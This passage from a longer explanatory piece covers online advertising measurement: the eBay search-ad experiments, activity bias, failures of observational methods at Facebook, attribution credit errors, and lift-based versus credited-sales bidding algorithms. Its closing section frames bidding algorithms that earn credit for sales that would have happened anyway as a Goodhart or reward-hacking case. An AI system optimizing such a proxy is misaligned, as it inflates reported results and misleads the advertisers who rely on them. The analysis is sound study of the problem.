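Return is revenue divided by spending, minus one, so −100% again means no effect. The paper's introduction gives the return with controls more cautiously, as over 1,400%.

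The regressions fail because of how advertisers pay for search ads. A newspaper ad costs the same however many readers want the product, but spending on search ads rises whenever more people search and click, which they do when they are keen to shop. Spending and sales therefore rise together even if the ads do nothing. Controls for region and date account for the difference between New York and a small rural market and for the Christmas rush, but not for a burst of interest in one region on one day.

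Blake and colleagues put eBay's annual US revenue at $2,881 million and its spending on the ads at $51 million. If the ads added 0.66% to sales, they brought in about $18.9 million, or 37 cents for each dollar spent, which is a return of −63%.

The 95% range includes a return of −100%, so the experiment could not show that the ads had any effect. It only narrowly ruled out that they broke even, and that conclusion depends on the spending figure. eBay would not release its accounts, so Blake and colleagues used a 2010 news report. If eBay had spent $49 million, the range would include breaking even, and if it had spent more than $51 million, the return would be worse. No plausible correction would bring the return near 1,400%.

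### Which customers produced the gap

The ads did work on some people. Blake and colleagues grouped users by how often they had bought from eBay in the previous year. Ads increased new registrations and raised sales to users who had bought only one or two items, but the effect was close to zero for users with three or more purchases. Ads also had no effect on people who had bought within the past two months, and a clear effect on those who had not bought anything for over a year.

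Blake and colleagues conclude that search ads work by informing people, and regular customers already know what eBay sells. The type of product made no consistent difference. Fewer than 5% of the 378 product categories showed a statistically significant effect, no more than chance alone would produce.

But regular customers accounted for most of the clicks and credited sales, so eBay was paying mainly to reach people whom the ads did not influence. Even users who bought more than 50 times a year made about 4% of their purchases after clicking a paid ad.

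An attribution report can't show how many buyers would have bought without the ad. Suppose 1,000 people click an ad at 50 cents a click. Of these, 900 are regular customers, 90 of whom buy something, and 100 are newcomers, ten of whom buy something. All 90 regulars who bought, and five of the ten newcomers who did, would have bought anyway.

| | Cost of clicks | Credited sales | Incremental sales | Cost per credited sale | Cost per incremental sale |
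|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars | $450 | 90 | 0 | $5 | no incremental sales |
| Newcomers | $50 | 10 | 5 | $5 | $10 |

The two groups look equally good by cost per credited sale, so the advertiser would have no reason to stop advertising to the regulars, even though they account for nine tenths of its costs and produce no gains.

The experiment covers only short-term sales. A newcomer who finds eBay through an ad may keep buying for years, and Blake and colleagues did not try to estimate the value of those later purchases. Counting them would raise the estimated return on ads aimed at newcomers, but would change little for ads that regulars click, since those customers keep coming back without the ads.

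Counting incremental clicks instead of credited sales would not have solved the problem. For every 100 paid clicks eBay lost during the test, its total clicks fell by about 58, so most of the paid clicks would not have happened without the ads. Google researchers had earlier estimated this share at 89% for search advertisers. Yet eBay lost hardly any sales. A shopper may go back and forth between Google and eBay several times before buying one item, and without the ads she makes fewer trips but still buys it.

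Display ads show a milder version of this pattern. In the 432 Google experiments, Johnson and colleagues found that a 10% rise in site visits typically came with only a 5.1% rise in conversions, because the additional visits were less likely than ordinary ones to lead to a conversion.

### Why busy days make ads look effective

The regressions at eBay used only region, date and spending. Ad platforms have far more data on each user, so a model that used it might find people who didn't see the ad but were otherwise just like those who did. Such people are hard to find because users' own behaviour and the platform's choices both affect who sees which ads.

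People can see an online ad only while they are online, and on days when they browse more, they also search, click and buy more. Seeing an ad is therefore correlated with almost everything else people do online. Lewis, Rao and Reiley named this correlation "activity bias" in 2011.

A 2015 chapter by Lewis and colleagues describes one of their experiments, in which a national brand advertised on Yahoo for a single day. Among people who saw the ad, searches related to the brand roughly doubled that day compared with the days before and after. From these records alone, an analyst would have judged the campaign very successful. But searches for the brand rose almost as much in a control group that saw an unrelated ad. Lewis and colleagues reported that the true effect was an increase of 5.1%.

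In another experiment, people were much more likely to open an account with the advertiser's competitor on the day they saw the ad, although the ad had almost no effect on those sign-ups.

The same person is busier on some days than on others, and she is more likely to see the ad on a busy day. Comparing her with her own past behaviour, a common way to remove differences between people, therefore doesn't help here.

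Statistical models can also underestimate an effect. In the 2007 Yahoo experiment with a North American retailer, the randomised comparison suggested that the ads raised sales by nearly 5%. The researchers then ignored the control group and compared people in the treatment group who had seen the ads with those who hadn't. In this comparison, the ads seemed to reduce sales by three times the increase estimated in the experiment. Heavy users of Yahoo saw more ads but tended to buy less from this retailer. The false result was also highly statistically significant, so a standard significance test would not have revealed the error.

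Errors like these are hard to avoid because ads explain so little of the variation in what people buy. For the typical retail campaign described earlier, which raises sales by 35 cents per person against a standard deviation of $75, the share of the variance that the ads explain is

R² = ¼ × (0.35 / 75)² ≈ 0.000005

Suppose the people who see the ad differ from the rest in a way the model leaves out, and this difference explains just 0.01% of the variance. By the same formula, the difference is worth $1.50 per person, more than four times the effect of the ads. Lewis and colleagues argue that nobody should be confident enough in a model to rule out an omission that small.

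### How an ad auction picks likely buyers

Facebook's auction adds a second kind of selection. An advertiser chooses an objective, such as purchases, and a target audience. Each time someone in that audience opens a page, the auction ranks the competing ads by the advertiser's bid, the predicted probability that this user will do what the advertiser wants, and the ad's quality. The platform keeps updating its predictions during the campaign. People already likely to buy are therefore more likely to see the ad, and any fair comparison between people who saw it and people who didn't has to correct for that.

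In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the usual statistical methods could recover the effect measured by experiment. They reanalysed 15 American advertising experiments at Facebook as if there had been no control group. The methods, based on matching and regression, generally overestimated the ads' effect. Gordon and colleagues report that in half of the experiments, the estimated percentage increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three whichever method they used.

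Fifteen experiments is a small sample, and better methods have since appeared. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) therefore repeated the exercise in *Close Enough?* with 663 experiments that American advertisers ran on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment lasted 30 days and included 7.4 million people. Many of the experiments measured several outcomes, giving 1,673 effects to compare.

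The researchers had over 5,000 facts about each user, including age, number of friends, interests, recent online activity and past conversions with the same advertiser. They also had Facebook's prediction of how likely the user was to convert if she saw the ad, made when she was first considered in the auction. Few advertisers or outside measurement firms could obtain data this detailed.

As in the earlier study, they set the control group aside and looked only at the treatment group, in which typically 77% of people had seen the ad and 23% had not. They tried two methods:

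- Propensity score matching estimates each person's probability of seeing the ad from the recorded facts. The researchers sorted people into 100 bands by this probability and, within each band, compared those who saw the ad with those who didn't.
- Double machine learning adds a second model, which predicts whether each person will convert. It then checks whether people who saw the ad when the first model didn't expect it also converted more than the second model expected. Each model makes predictions only for people whose data it did not train on, which prevents it from simply memorising them.

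They compared the results with those of the experiments, giving each effect as a percentage of the baseline rate.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

These are medians. A 5% increase means that the ad caused about one in 21 of the conversions among people who saw it. Double machine learning would have estimated the share at about one in five.

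The models removed some of the bias. In roughly four out of five cases, both came closer to the experimental result than a raw comparison of people who had and hadn't seen the ad. But the double machine learning estimates still differed from the experimental results by a statistically significant amount in about three quarters of cases.

The errors also vary too much for a single correction factor to fix. In campaigns where the experiments found that ads raised final-step conversions by around 4%, the middle half of the double machine learning estimates ranged from a 62% fall to a 41% rise.

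### Why the researchers blame the data

Gordon and colleagues call the failure "more of a 'data problem' than a 'model problem'". Both methods work only if the records contain every confounder. To meet this condition at Facebook, an analyst would need to know why each ad appeared. An ad must enter an auction, win it, and then appear on the part of the page the user reaches. These steps depend on the platform's predictions at that moment and on the competing ads.

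Platforms typically don't keep all the data their ad auctions use. Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points. Storing them all would be extremely expensive, and hard to justify when the platform can run an experiment instead. The researchers' data on each user came mostly from the Sunday before the campaign began, but the auctions went on for a month. If a woman starts looking for boots on the tenth day of a campaign, the auction may respond to her new interest straight away, but a model that has only older data can't, however flexible it is.

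This diagnosis is plausible but unproven, since the researchers never had the auction data to test it. They point to a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who built a system for buying ads and so could record every bid. With that data, Tunuguntla estimated an effect that matched an experiment's result. This one success supports their view but doesn't show that the approach would work at Facebook's scale.

The models' errors were smaller when campaigns sought new customers than when they retargeted people who had already dealt with the advertiser. Errors were also smaller when few people would have converted without the ad. If nobody buys without seeing the ad, there are no baseline sales that a model could wrongly attribute to it. The models also did better when fewer people in the treatment group had seen the ad, probably because that left more people to compare with. The average error was large even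 in these favourable cases.

### Ads that do work

Many online ads have measurable effects, so the eBay result does not generalise to all online advertising. Johnson and colleagues wrote partly in response to the scepticism it had encouraged. Of 347 Google display experiments that recorded site visits, 195 showed a statistically significant increase. If none of the ads had worked, chance would have produced about nine such results. Conversions showed a statistically significant increase in 53 of 184 experiments, compared with about five expected by chance. At Facebook, 1,160 of the 1,673 measured effects were positive and statistically significant.

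These advertisers had chosen to run experiments, and most had large campaigns, so others may get different results. Results also varied widely in the Google experiments, where the middle 90% of effects on conversions ranged from a 9% fall to an 83% rise.

An ad that works can still receive far too much credit. The median rise in conversions in the Google experiments was 8%, so an ad with that effect would add eight conversions to every 100 that would have happened anyway. A rule that credited the ad with every conversion would count all 108, more than 13 times the number the ad caused.

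The measured effect also depends on when measurement stops. Johnson and colleagues found that the average gain in site visits grew by 16% in the four weeks after campaigns ended. The typical campaign's gain grew by only 3%, so a few campaigns with long-lasting effects account for much of that average. In 32% of campaigns, part of the gain disappeared afterwards, which suggests that the ads had led some people to visit sooner rather than to make extra visits. An attribution rule that stops counting when a campaign ends would give too little credit to campaigns with lasting effects and too much to those whose gains partly disappear.

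### When rivals bid on a company's name

eBay's result for ads on its own name also has limits. Ju, Zhao and Aral (2025), in *Advertising Spillovers in Mobile Apps*, review later tests of search ads, in which unpaid results made up for much less of the loss. When the car-shopping site Edmunds.com repeated eBay's experiment, unpaid search recovered less than half of the paid traffic. Golden and Horton (2020) and Simonov and Hill (2019), who both studied how search ads affect competitors, found that 37% to 38% of the traffic was substitution between paid and unpaid links. Simonov, Nosko and Rao (2018) examined competition for brand names directly, and Ju and colleagues cite them for the finding that less popular brands see less substitution.

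As in the Louboutin example, the value of an ad depends partly on who would take its place. Suppose 1,000 people search for the boot shop by name. With the shop's ad at the top of the page, 950 of them reach its site, 600 by clicking the ad. If no rival wants the space, 945 would still reach the site without the ad, so the 600 paid clicks bring five additional visitors. If a rival would take the top position and draw people away, perhaps only 750 would reach the site without the ad, so the 600 clicks bring 200 additional visitors, even though the shop's attribution report is the same in both cases.

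Blake and colleagues compare advertising on a competitor's name to a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies would both save money if neither advertised on the other's name, but each can gain by advertising while the other holds back. After eBay stopped buying ads on its own name, it did not see competitors start buying them, although some retailers had long been bidding on phrases like "ebay shoes". A less famous company with more aggressive competitors could lose many more customers by stopping its ads. A short test might also give it a misleading answer, because competitors need time to notice that the ads are gone and place their own.

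### Sales that credit misses

Credit falls short when people buy somewhere the attribution system can't see, such as the physical shops in the 2007 Yahoo experiment. Online marketplaces create a similar gap. Konitzer (2026), in *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal*, considers people who discover a product through an ad on a video app but buy it from a marketplace they trust more. If a share *t* of the people whom the ad persuades buy elsewhere, and the system manages to link a share *m* of those purchases back to the ad, then

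credited sales / incremental sales = 1 − t × (1 − m)

Suppose an ad persuades 1,000 people to buy boots, 30% of them buy through a marketplace, and the system traces a tenth of those marketplace purchases. The ad receives credit for 730 sales. Dividing the credit differently among the ads on the path can't recover the other 270 sales, because they are not in the data.

An error in credit can cause a larger error in the budget. Suppose sales grow with the square root of advertising spending, so each additional dollar achieves less than the one before. An advertiser who keeps spending until the credited return on the last dollar falls to a fixed target will spend 0.73², or 53%, of what the true return would justify. Konitzer, who works for GrowthLoop, a company that runs incrementality experiments for advertisers, offers a model rather than measurements. The formula also assumes that the ad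 persuaded every credited buyer, so it describes only one of the two errors in credit.

Ju and colleagues found evidence that attribution also misses installs that ads cause without a click. They studied six mobile games from a large American developer that stopped almost all its advertising worldwide for about three weeks. Installs that followed an ad click collapsed. Installs without a click, which the developer had treated as free, fell too, by around 27%.

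The likely explanation is the app stores' charts, which rank apps largely by recent installs. Installs from ads move a game up the chart, where more people find it. During the shutdown, the games' rank numbers grew by a factor of two to three, equivalent to a drop from 20th place to between 46th and 66th. People who found a game through the chart may never have seen an ad, and no attribution rule based on users' paths would credit an ad for such an install.

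This effect would also distort an ordinary experiment, much as spillover between regions does. If installs in the treatment group push a game up the chart, people in the holdout group also see it ranked higher and install it more often, so the measured lift is too small. Only a test that changes advertising for the whole market, such as this shutdown, can measure the full effect.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The developer stopped its ads everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group. In eBay's first test, using a comparison group reduced an apparent loss of 5.6% to 0.5%. The developer had also increased its spending in the weeks before the shutdown, which made the later fall look steeper. When Ju and colleagues examined ordinary changes in spending over 500 days, they found 32 paid installs and 2.2 unpaid ones for each $100, and the unpaid figure was not statistically different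 from zero. The fall in the games' chart positions makes some effect likely, but the shutdown alone can't show how many installs the developer would gain from a normal campaign.

### When credit runs too high or too low

Credit makes two separate errors: it includes sales that would have happened anyway, and it leaves out sales that the ads caused. Let *s* be the share of incremental conversions that an attribution rule credits to the ad, and *b* the share of baseline conversions that it credits. For the people who saw the ad,

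credited conversions / incremental conversions = s + b × p0 / lift

In the boot shop's campaign, p0 was 1.6% and the lift was 0.4 points, so p0 / lift is 4. A last-view rule that credits every buyer has s = b = 1, which gives the earlier ratio of 5. If a last-click rule credits 15% of each kind of buyer, the ratio is 0.15 + 0.15 × 4 = 0.75. Incremental sales to people who never saw the ad, as with the app charts, lower the ratio further.

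Credit is therefore too high when the baseline is large compared with the lift and the rule can easily connect baseline buyers to an ad. This is the case for retargeting, ads on a famous company's own name, and ads that regular customers click. It is also the case for campaigns in which the platform targets people who are about to buy, especially if the rule counts ads that users saw but did not click. If ads raise conversions by 8%, crediting them with 8% of baseline buyers already equals their true effect, so crediting any incremental sales as well overstates it.

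Credit understates an ad's effect when few people would buy without the ad and the system misses many of those who buy because of it. This is most likely for a little-known company whose customers see an ad without clicking, then buy in a shop, on another website or after the attribution window has closed. Competition can also make credit too low, because it raises an ad's effect without raising its credit.

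One campaign can have both errors, and they may offset each other. If the boot shop's rule credited 20% of each kind of buyer, the ratio would be exactly 1. The report would show the correct total of 400 sales, but 320 of those buyers would have bought anyway, and the rule would have missed 320 of the 400 people whom the ad persuaded. The balance between the errors also varies between campaigns, which helps explain why last-click conversions accounted for only 19% of the variation in measured effects across 2,226 experiments at Meta, a figure Konitzer cites.

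## What does a bidding algorithm learn when it is rewarded for credited sales?

A bidding algorithm follows a policy that sets its bid for each ad space based on the user and where the ad would appear. Training adjusts the policy to increase its reward. The reward is usually for credited sales, which are sales that the attribution rule assigns to an ad the system bought.

Such a system can go wrong if it is rewarded for the wrong thing, or if its training data give a wrong estimate of what it is rewarded for. Moriwaki, Hayakawa and colleagues (2020) noted in *Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* that earlier researchers had corrected one fault or the other, but not both together.

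### Two rules for buying an ad

Suppose a sale is worth v to the advertiser and showing the ad to one user costs c. If the system buys the ad space, the user makes a purchase with probability p1, so the advertiser expects v × p1 − c. If the system doesn't buy it, she still makes a purchase with probability p0, and the advertiser expects v × p0. The ad is worth buying when the first amount is larger:

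v × p1 − c > v × p0, which is the same as v × (p1 − p0) > c

A credited reward changes one side of this comparison. Take the simplest attribution rule, which credits the system with every sale to a user who saw its ad. When a user buys without seeing the ad, the advertiser still gets the money, but the system's reward is zero. The system therefore compares v × p1 − c with zero, and buys the ad space when

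v × p1 > c

The two rules give different results whenever the price lies between v × (p1 − p0) and v × p1. In the boot shop's campaign, p1 was 2%, p0 was 1.6%, and each sale earned $40. The credited reward justifies paying up to 80 cents per person, but the lift justifies only 16 cents. The shop paid 50 cents, so it lost 34 cents on each of 100,000 people, or the $34,000 calculated earlier.

Less generous attribution rules can cause the opposite mistake. If last-click attribution credits the system with only 15% of these buyers, the ad seems to be worth 12 cents per person. At a price of 14 cents, the system would turn down an ad that would have paid for itself.

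### Why exploration does not repair the reward

Learning systems often explore, meaning they sometimes choose at random to find out what happens. Suppose the boot shop's system explores perfectly. For a month it tosses a coin for every user and shows the ad only on heads.

Of the users who see the ad, 2% buy boots, so the system learns that showing the ad earns 80 cents before costs. Of the users who don't see it, 1.6% buy boots, but the system gets no reward for those sales because there is no ad to credit, so it learns that withholding the ad earns nothing. Both estimates are accurate for the reward the system receives. Another month of coin tosses would make them more precise, but the buying rule would still be wrong.

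If the reward counted every sale, with or without an ad, the system would learn the right rule from the same coin tosses. Withholding the ad would then earn 64 cents per person, and showing it would earn only 16 cents more.

In *From Prediction to Incrementality*, Wei, Bencina and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation at LinkedIn that shows how this fault survives in randomised data. They used public records of random product recommendations, which they regrouped into four types of recommendation and an option to recommend nothing. One model predicted how likely people were to respond, and another predicted the lift. Each recommendation cost 10 cents. The response model recommended something to everyone, while the lift model recommended nothing to about 9% of people. The lift model's average return after costs was 46 cents per person, against 39 cents for the response model, but the margins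 of error were 13 and 18 cents, so the difference could be due to chance.

### How past targeting distorts the estimate

Training data usually come from an earlier version of the system, which bid more for some users than for others, rather than from random assignment. Moriwaki and colleagues explain that higher bids are more likely to win auctions, so the data overrepresent the users for whom the old system bid most. The new system has to estimate the value of every user, including the kinds the old system rarely won.

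As in the Facebook experiments, the data also rarely include everything that influenced who saw the ad. Two users with identical records may differ in how keen they are to buy, and the keener one is more likely to have seen the ad. Among users with the same records, those who saw the ad then buy at a higher rate than p1, the rate that would result from showing it to all of them.

Suppose 1,000 users have identical records, and an ad has no effect on any of them. Of these users, 200 already plan to buy boots, and 10% of them will do so this week. Of the other 800, 1% will. Altogether 28 people buy, so p1 and p0 are both 2.8%.

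The old system also had data on the pages people had viewed in the past few minutes. The stored records don't include this data. The system showed the ad to 160 of the 200 planners and 160 of the 800 other people. On average, 5.5% of the people who saw the ad bought boots, compared with 1.5% of those who didn't. The table shows how four systems would estimate the value of showing the ad, at $40 per sale.

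| What the system estimates | Data from past targeting | Data from random exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Credited sales | $2.20 | $1.12 |
| Lift | $1.59 | $0 |

Only the system that corrects both faults estimates that the ad is worth nothing. Randomising the data halves the first system's error, but it still overvalues the ad by $1.12. Switching to lift without randomising reduces the error even less, because the difference between people who saw the ad and people who didn't mostly reflects the difference between planners and others.

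### An example with two users

*Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2016) proposes lift-based bidding, in which the bid is proportional to p1 − p0, to correct the first of these faults. In the usual practice, which the paper calls value-based bidding, the bid is proportional to p1.

The paper's example has two users. User a buys with probability 0.04 if she sees the ad and 0.03 if she doesn't. For user b, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.001. The advertiser pays $100 per credited sale, and the highest rival bid for each user is $3.50. A value-based bidder offers $4 for user a and $2 for user b, so it wins only user a. A lift-based bidder might offer $2 for user a and $3.80 for user b, so it wins only user b.

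Both bidders pay $3.50, but the second produces more sales. Showing the ad to user a gives 0.04 + 0.001 = 0.041 expected sales in all, and showing it to user b gives 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05.

Xu and colleagues use the example to show which user the advertiser should prefer. The example also shows that neither ad is worth its price if a sale is worth $100.

| Ads bought | Expected sales | Value at $100 per sale | Cost of ad space | Value minus cost |
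|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | $3.10 | $0 | $3.10 |
| User a | 0.041 | $4.10 | $3.50 | $0.60 |
| User b | 0.050 | $5.00 | $3.50 | $1.50 |
| Both | 0.060 | $6.00 | $7.00 | −$1.00 |

The ad adds $1.00 of sales from user a and $1.90 from user b. A sale would have to be worth more than $184 for user b's ad to pay for itself, and more than $350 for user a's. Rewarding the algorithm for credited sales therefore distorts how much it spends as well as whom it targets.

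The lift-based bidder in the example corrects the targeting but not the size of the bids. It offers $3.80 for a lift of 0.019, or $200 per incremental sale, which is twice what a sale is worth. Xu and colleagues scale up the bids deliberately, because a bidder that offered $100 per incremental sale would seldom win against rivals that bid on p1. Their formula multiplies the price of a sale by the ratio of average p1 to average lift. This leaves the average bid unchanged but moves money towards people the ad is more likely to influence.

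For the boot shop, that ratio is 5, so a bidder using the formula would pay up to $200 for each incremental sale, although a sale earns only $40. To make a profit, an advertiser has to use the unscaled rule and win fewer auctions.

### Why lift-based bidding costs the bidder more

Advertisers often hire a company to bid for them. In the arrangement that Xu and colleagues study, the advertiser pays this company a fixed price for each credited sale, and the company pays for the ad space. User a's ad space and user b's each cost the company $3.50. It can expect $4 in fees if it buys user a's but only $2 if it buys user b's, even though buying user b's is better for the advertiser.

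Their first two theorems extend this conflict to any number of users. The only bidders are two companies acting on behalf of the same advertiser, one bidding by value and the other by lift. The higher bidder wins each ad space and pays the loser's bid, as in a second-price auction. Under last-touch attribution, the company that shows the ad gets full credit if the user then buys. The bids are scaled so that both companies get the same number of credited sales.

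The first theorem says that the advertiser would get more sales from the lift-based company than from the value-based one. The second says that the lift-based company pays more for its ad space. Both results appear in a small case with one user like a and two like b, and the same bids as before:

| | Value-based company | Lift-based company |
|---|---|---|
| Users won | User a | Both users like b |
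| Credited sales | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Incremental sales | 0.01 | 0.038 |
| Cost of ad space | $2 | $4 |
| Cost per credited sale | $50 | $100 |
| Cost per incremental sale | $200 | $105 |

The first theorem holds because each company wins the users for whom its bid is higher. The lift-based company therefore wins the users with the most lift per credited sale. Both companies have the same number of credited sales, so the lift-based company gets more lift in total.

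The second theorem follows because each company pays its rival's bid for every user it wins. The value-based company always bids $100 × p1, so the lift-based company pays exactly $100 per credited sale. The lift-based company bids less than $100 × p1 for the users it loses, so the value-based company pays less than $100 per credited sale.

Most display ad auctions now use first-price rules, under which winners pay their own bids. If neither company changed its bids, the lift-based one would still pay more per credited sale, $190 compared with $100 for the value-based one. In practice, both would probably lower their bids.

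Two more theorems cover attribution rules that give the company only part of the credit for a sale. The same conflict arises under all of them except one, which credits the company in proportion to lift / p1. This ratio is 25% for user a and 95% for user b. Under that rule, expected credit is proportional to expected incremental sales, so maximising one also maximises the other. Lewis and Wong propose the same ratio as an attribution rule and call it the "incrementality share".

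Such a rule would be hard to introduce. Moriwaki, Hayakawa and colleagues (2022), in *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System*, note that the advertiser and the bidding company would have to agree on an estimate of lift, and that the industry has little incentive to give up a simple, familiar billing rule.

### The test at Yahoo

Xu and colleagues tested lift-based bidding on Yahoo's ad-buying platform with five advertisers. They randomly divided users into three equal groups. One group saw no ads from the platform, one saw ads bought by a value-based bidder, and one saw ads bought by a lift-based bidder. Each advertiser split its budget equally between the two bidders. The campaigns ran for one week, and the researchers counted conversions for three weeks from the start.

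| Advertiser | Conversions without ads | Value-based bidder | Lift-based bidder | Credited to each bidder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 642 | 714 (+11.2%) | 826 (+28.7%) | 50 |
| 2 | 823 | 896 (+8.9%) | 980 (+19.1%) | 80 |
| 3 | 1,438 | 1,477 (+2.7%) | 1,509 (+4.9%) | 240 |
| 4 | 1,892 | 2,016 (+6.6%) | 2,471 (+30.6%) | 200 |
| 5 | 5,610 | 6,708 (+19.6%) | 8,291 (+47.8%) | 500 |

The lift-based bidder produced more conversions for all five advertisers. Because the advertisers paid a fixed price per credited conversion, equal budgets meant equal credit, and an attribution report would have shown no difference between the two bidders. For the fourth advertiser, each bidder received credit for 200 conversions, but the lift-based bidder added 579 and the other added 124.

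As the second theorem predicts, the lift-based bidder spent more on ad space, by between 1.2% and 37.8%. This extra spending is too small to explain the increase in incremental conversions, which was between 82% and 367%. The lift-based bidder also paid less per ad, probably because fewer rivals competed for the same users.

Xu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and some of the counts are small. If every conversion were independent, the difference between the two bidders would be much larger than chance would explain for advertisers 1, 4 and 5, borderline for advertiser 2, and could easily be due to chance for advertiser 3. The real uncertainty is greater because one person can convert several times. Advertiser 5 accounts for almost three quarters of the lift-based bidder's incremental conversions. The test is about ten years old and covers a single platform, so the size of the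 gains may not carry over to current systems.

The test mainly concerns the first fault. Xu and colleagues trained their model on a sample of all users, not only those who had seen an ad, because more than 90% of conversions happened without an earlier ad from the same advertiser. But past targeting had determined who saw the ads, and Moriwaki and colleagues note that the model did not correct for this. A lift-based bidder with better estimates might therefore achieve larger gains than the test found.

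Later tests gave similar but less clear results. Moriwaki and colleagues ran a one-week test for a Japanese department store from 29 September 2020, with about 267,000 people in each of five groups. Store visits were 0.4% higher with the usual bidder than without ads, and 1.5% to 1.8% higher with three lift-based bidders, each with a tenth of the usual bidder's budget. The standard error of each group's average was about 1.5%, so the test could not establish that any bidder had an effect.

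At LinkedIn, Wei and colleagues compared a lift-based system with the company's existing response-based one for eight weeks. The new system raised the company's measure of long-term value by 7.2%, with a 95% range from 0.3% to 14.1%. In an earlier version of the test, the new system showed fewer ads because it withheld those with no expected benefit, so comparing total sales was misleading. The researchers then constrained it to roughly the same number of ads and the same cost as the old system. The 7.2% gain therefore reflects better targeting and other changes to the system, but not any savings from buying fewer ads.

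### How credited results shape the next training data

A bidding system trains repeatedly, and each version influences the next one's training data. Credited sales raise the system's estimate of a group's value, which raises its bids for that group. It then wins more of the ad space shown to the group and records more credited sales, which go into the next training set.

Suppose the boot shop splits $1,000 a week between two kinds of ads. Each $1,000 spent on retargeting brings 40 credited sales, 4 of them incremental, and each $1,000 spent on ads to new customers brings 20, 15 of them incremental. The shop's software divides the budget equally in the first week, then in proportion to the previous week's credited sales.

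| Week | Spent on retargeting | Spent on new customers | Credited sales | Incremental sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $500 | 30.0 | 9.5 |
| 2 | $667 | $333 | 33.3 | 7.7 |
| 3 | $800 | $200 | 36.0 | 6.2 |
| 4 | $889 | $111 | 37.8 | 5.2 |
| 5 | $941 | $59 | 38.8 | 4.6 |

The shop's report improves every week, while the number of sales the ads cause falls by half. In reality, the shift would slow as the software ran out of likely buyers, because each additional dollar of retargeting would then bring fewer credited sales.

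People who set budgets can also favor ads that get credit for users who would have come anyway. *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, a paper on TikTok's advertising for new users, warns that credit rewards channels that "harvest existing demand". In eight comparisons from two markets, TikTok's attribution system credited the ads with 2.8 to 4.3 times as many new users as experiments showed they had added. After staff began using corrected figures to set budgets, the share of credited users who would have come anyway fell by about 15 percentage points, but without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the correction.

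The loop also makes underestimates of a group's chance of buying last longer than overestimates. Suppose a model overestimates new customers' chance of buying. It bids too much and wins the auctions, but fewer customers buy than it predicted, so it lowers its estimate. If it underestimates their chance of buying, it bids too little, loses the auctions and never gets the data that would correct the mistake.

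Recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users, have the same problem. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that users give feedback only on the items a system recommends, so adding it to the training data makes the data less representative. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how even small distortions can compound through this feedback loop.

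Exploration helps with this part of the loop. In a second simulation, Wei and colleagues started with data with very few examples of some actions, so the models' initial estimates for those actions were unreliable and sometimes had the wrong sign. A lift model that explored did worse at first than models that always followed their current best estimates, but overtook them after about 50 updates. The gain was greater when the initial data were more skewed.

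But exploration would not have kept the boot shop in the example above from wasting its budget. The software's figures for credited sales were exactly right from the first week, and more data on new customers would only have confirmed that they bring fewer credited sales.

A bidder that learns from credit also makes p0 harder to measure later. As it gets better at finding people who are about to buy, it shows the ad to nearly all of them. The few who don't see it may be unusual in other ways, so the data no longer contain a good comparison group.

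If many companies train their bidders on credit, they compete for the same likely buyers and push up the price of reaching them. Moriwaki and colleagues suggest that this explains why the usual bidder's prices were higher and less stable than the lift-based bidder's in their June 2020 test for a Japanese electronics retailer. The lift-based bidder reached 71% more of its users with at least one ad but got 46% fewer clicks per user, so a comparison based on clicks would have favored the usual bidder. Store visits were 0.9% higher with the lift-based bidder, but the difference was not statistically significant.

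### In what sense the learned objective is misleading

A system that learns to find people who were going to buy anyway is working as designed. It may predict p1 accurately, bid correctly for the reward it receives and earn more of it each week. The mistake is to read its results as sales that the ads caused. Lewis and Wong write that the usual ad-buying tools "optimize for the 'wrong' metric", and a more powerful algorithm would only optimise that metric more thoroughly.

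Standard checks can't reveal the problem because they measure how well the model predicts conversions. In one test, Wei and colleagues removed a set of user features from their model. The model became less accurate at predicting who would convert, but its basic version became better at ranking people by lift. They suggest that those features helped identify likely buyers without indicating whom an ad would influence.

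This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens. In its terms, incremental sales are the goal, and credited sales are the proxy that stands in for it.

In a causal Goodhart effect, someone acts on the proxy in a way that breaks its link to the goal. The best fit here is the form Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, which changes only the measure. Their example is a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything. When a system shows an ad to someone who has already decided to buy, it similarly turns an uncredited sale into a credited one without adding a sale. Unlike the teacher, the system does not intend to deceive, and its training data don't distinguish this way of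 earning credit from persuading someone to buy.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal effects of this kind can occur without uncertainty. This matches the first fault, which remains even if the system estimates p1 and p0 perfectly, as long as its reward counts only credited sales. The second fault consists of wrong estimates, so enough randomised data would remove it.

Credited sales also show what Manheim and Garrabrant call a regressional effect: when a proxy is the sum of the goal and another quantity, selecting for high values of the proxy also selects for high values of the other quantity. Here p1 is the lift plus the baseline rate, so a system that looks for users with a high p1 will find many whose baseline is high. The regressional effect explains why the system prefers user a to user b, and the causal effect explains why showing user a the ad earns so much credit for so little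 change in sales. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats the causal effect as a generalisation of the regressional one.

Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), the blog post that first set out these categories, gave no AI example of the causal effect. Garrabrant could not think of a good one and expected AI systems to avoid such errors easily, but Xu and colleagues had described an example the year before. The error is easy to avoid in theory, since the correct buying rule only subtracts p0. In practice, an advertiser has to withhold ads from some likely customers to measure p0. A bidding company that uses the correct rule also earns less as long as its clients pay for credited sales.

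## How do publishers and ad platforms respond to the rule that assigns credit?

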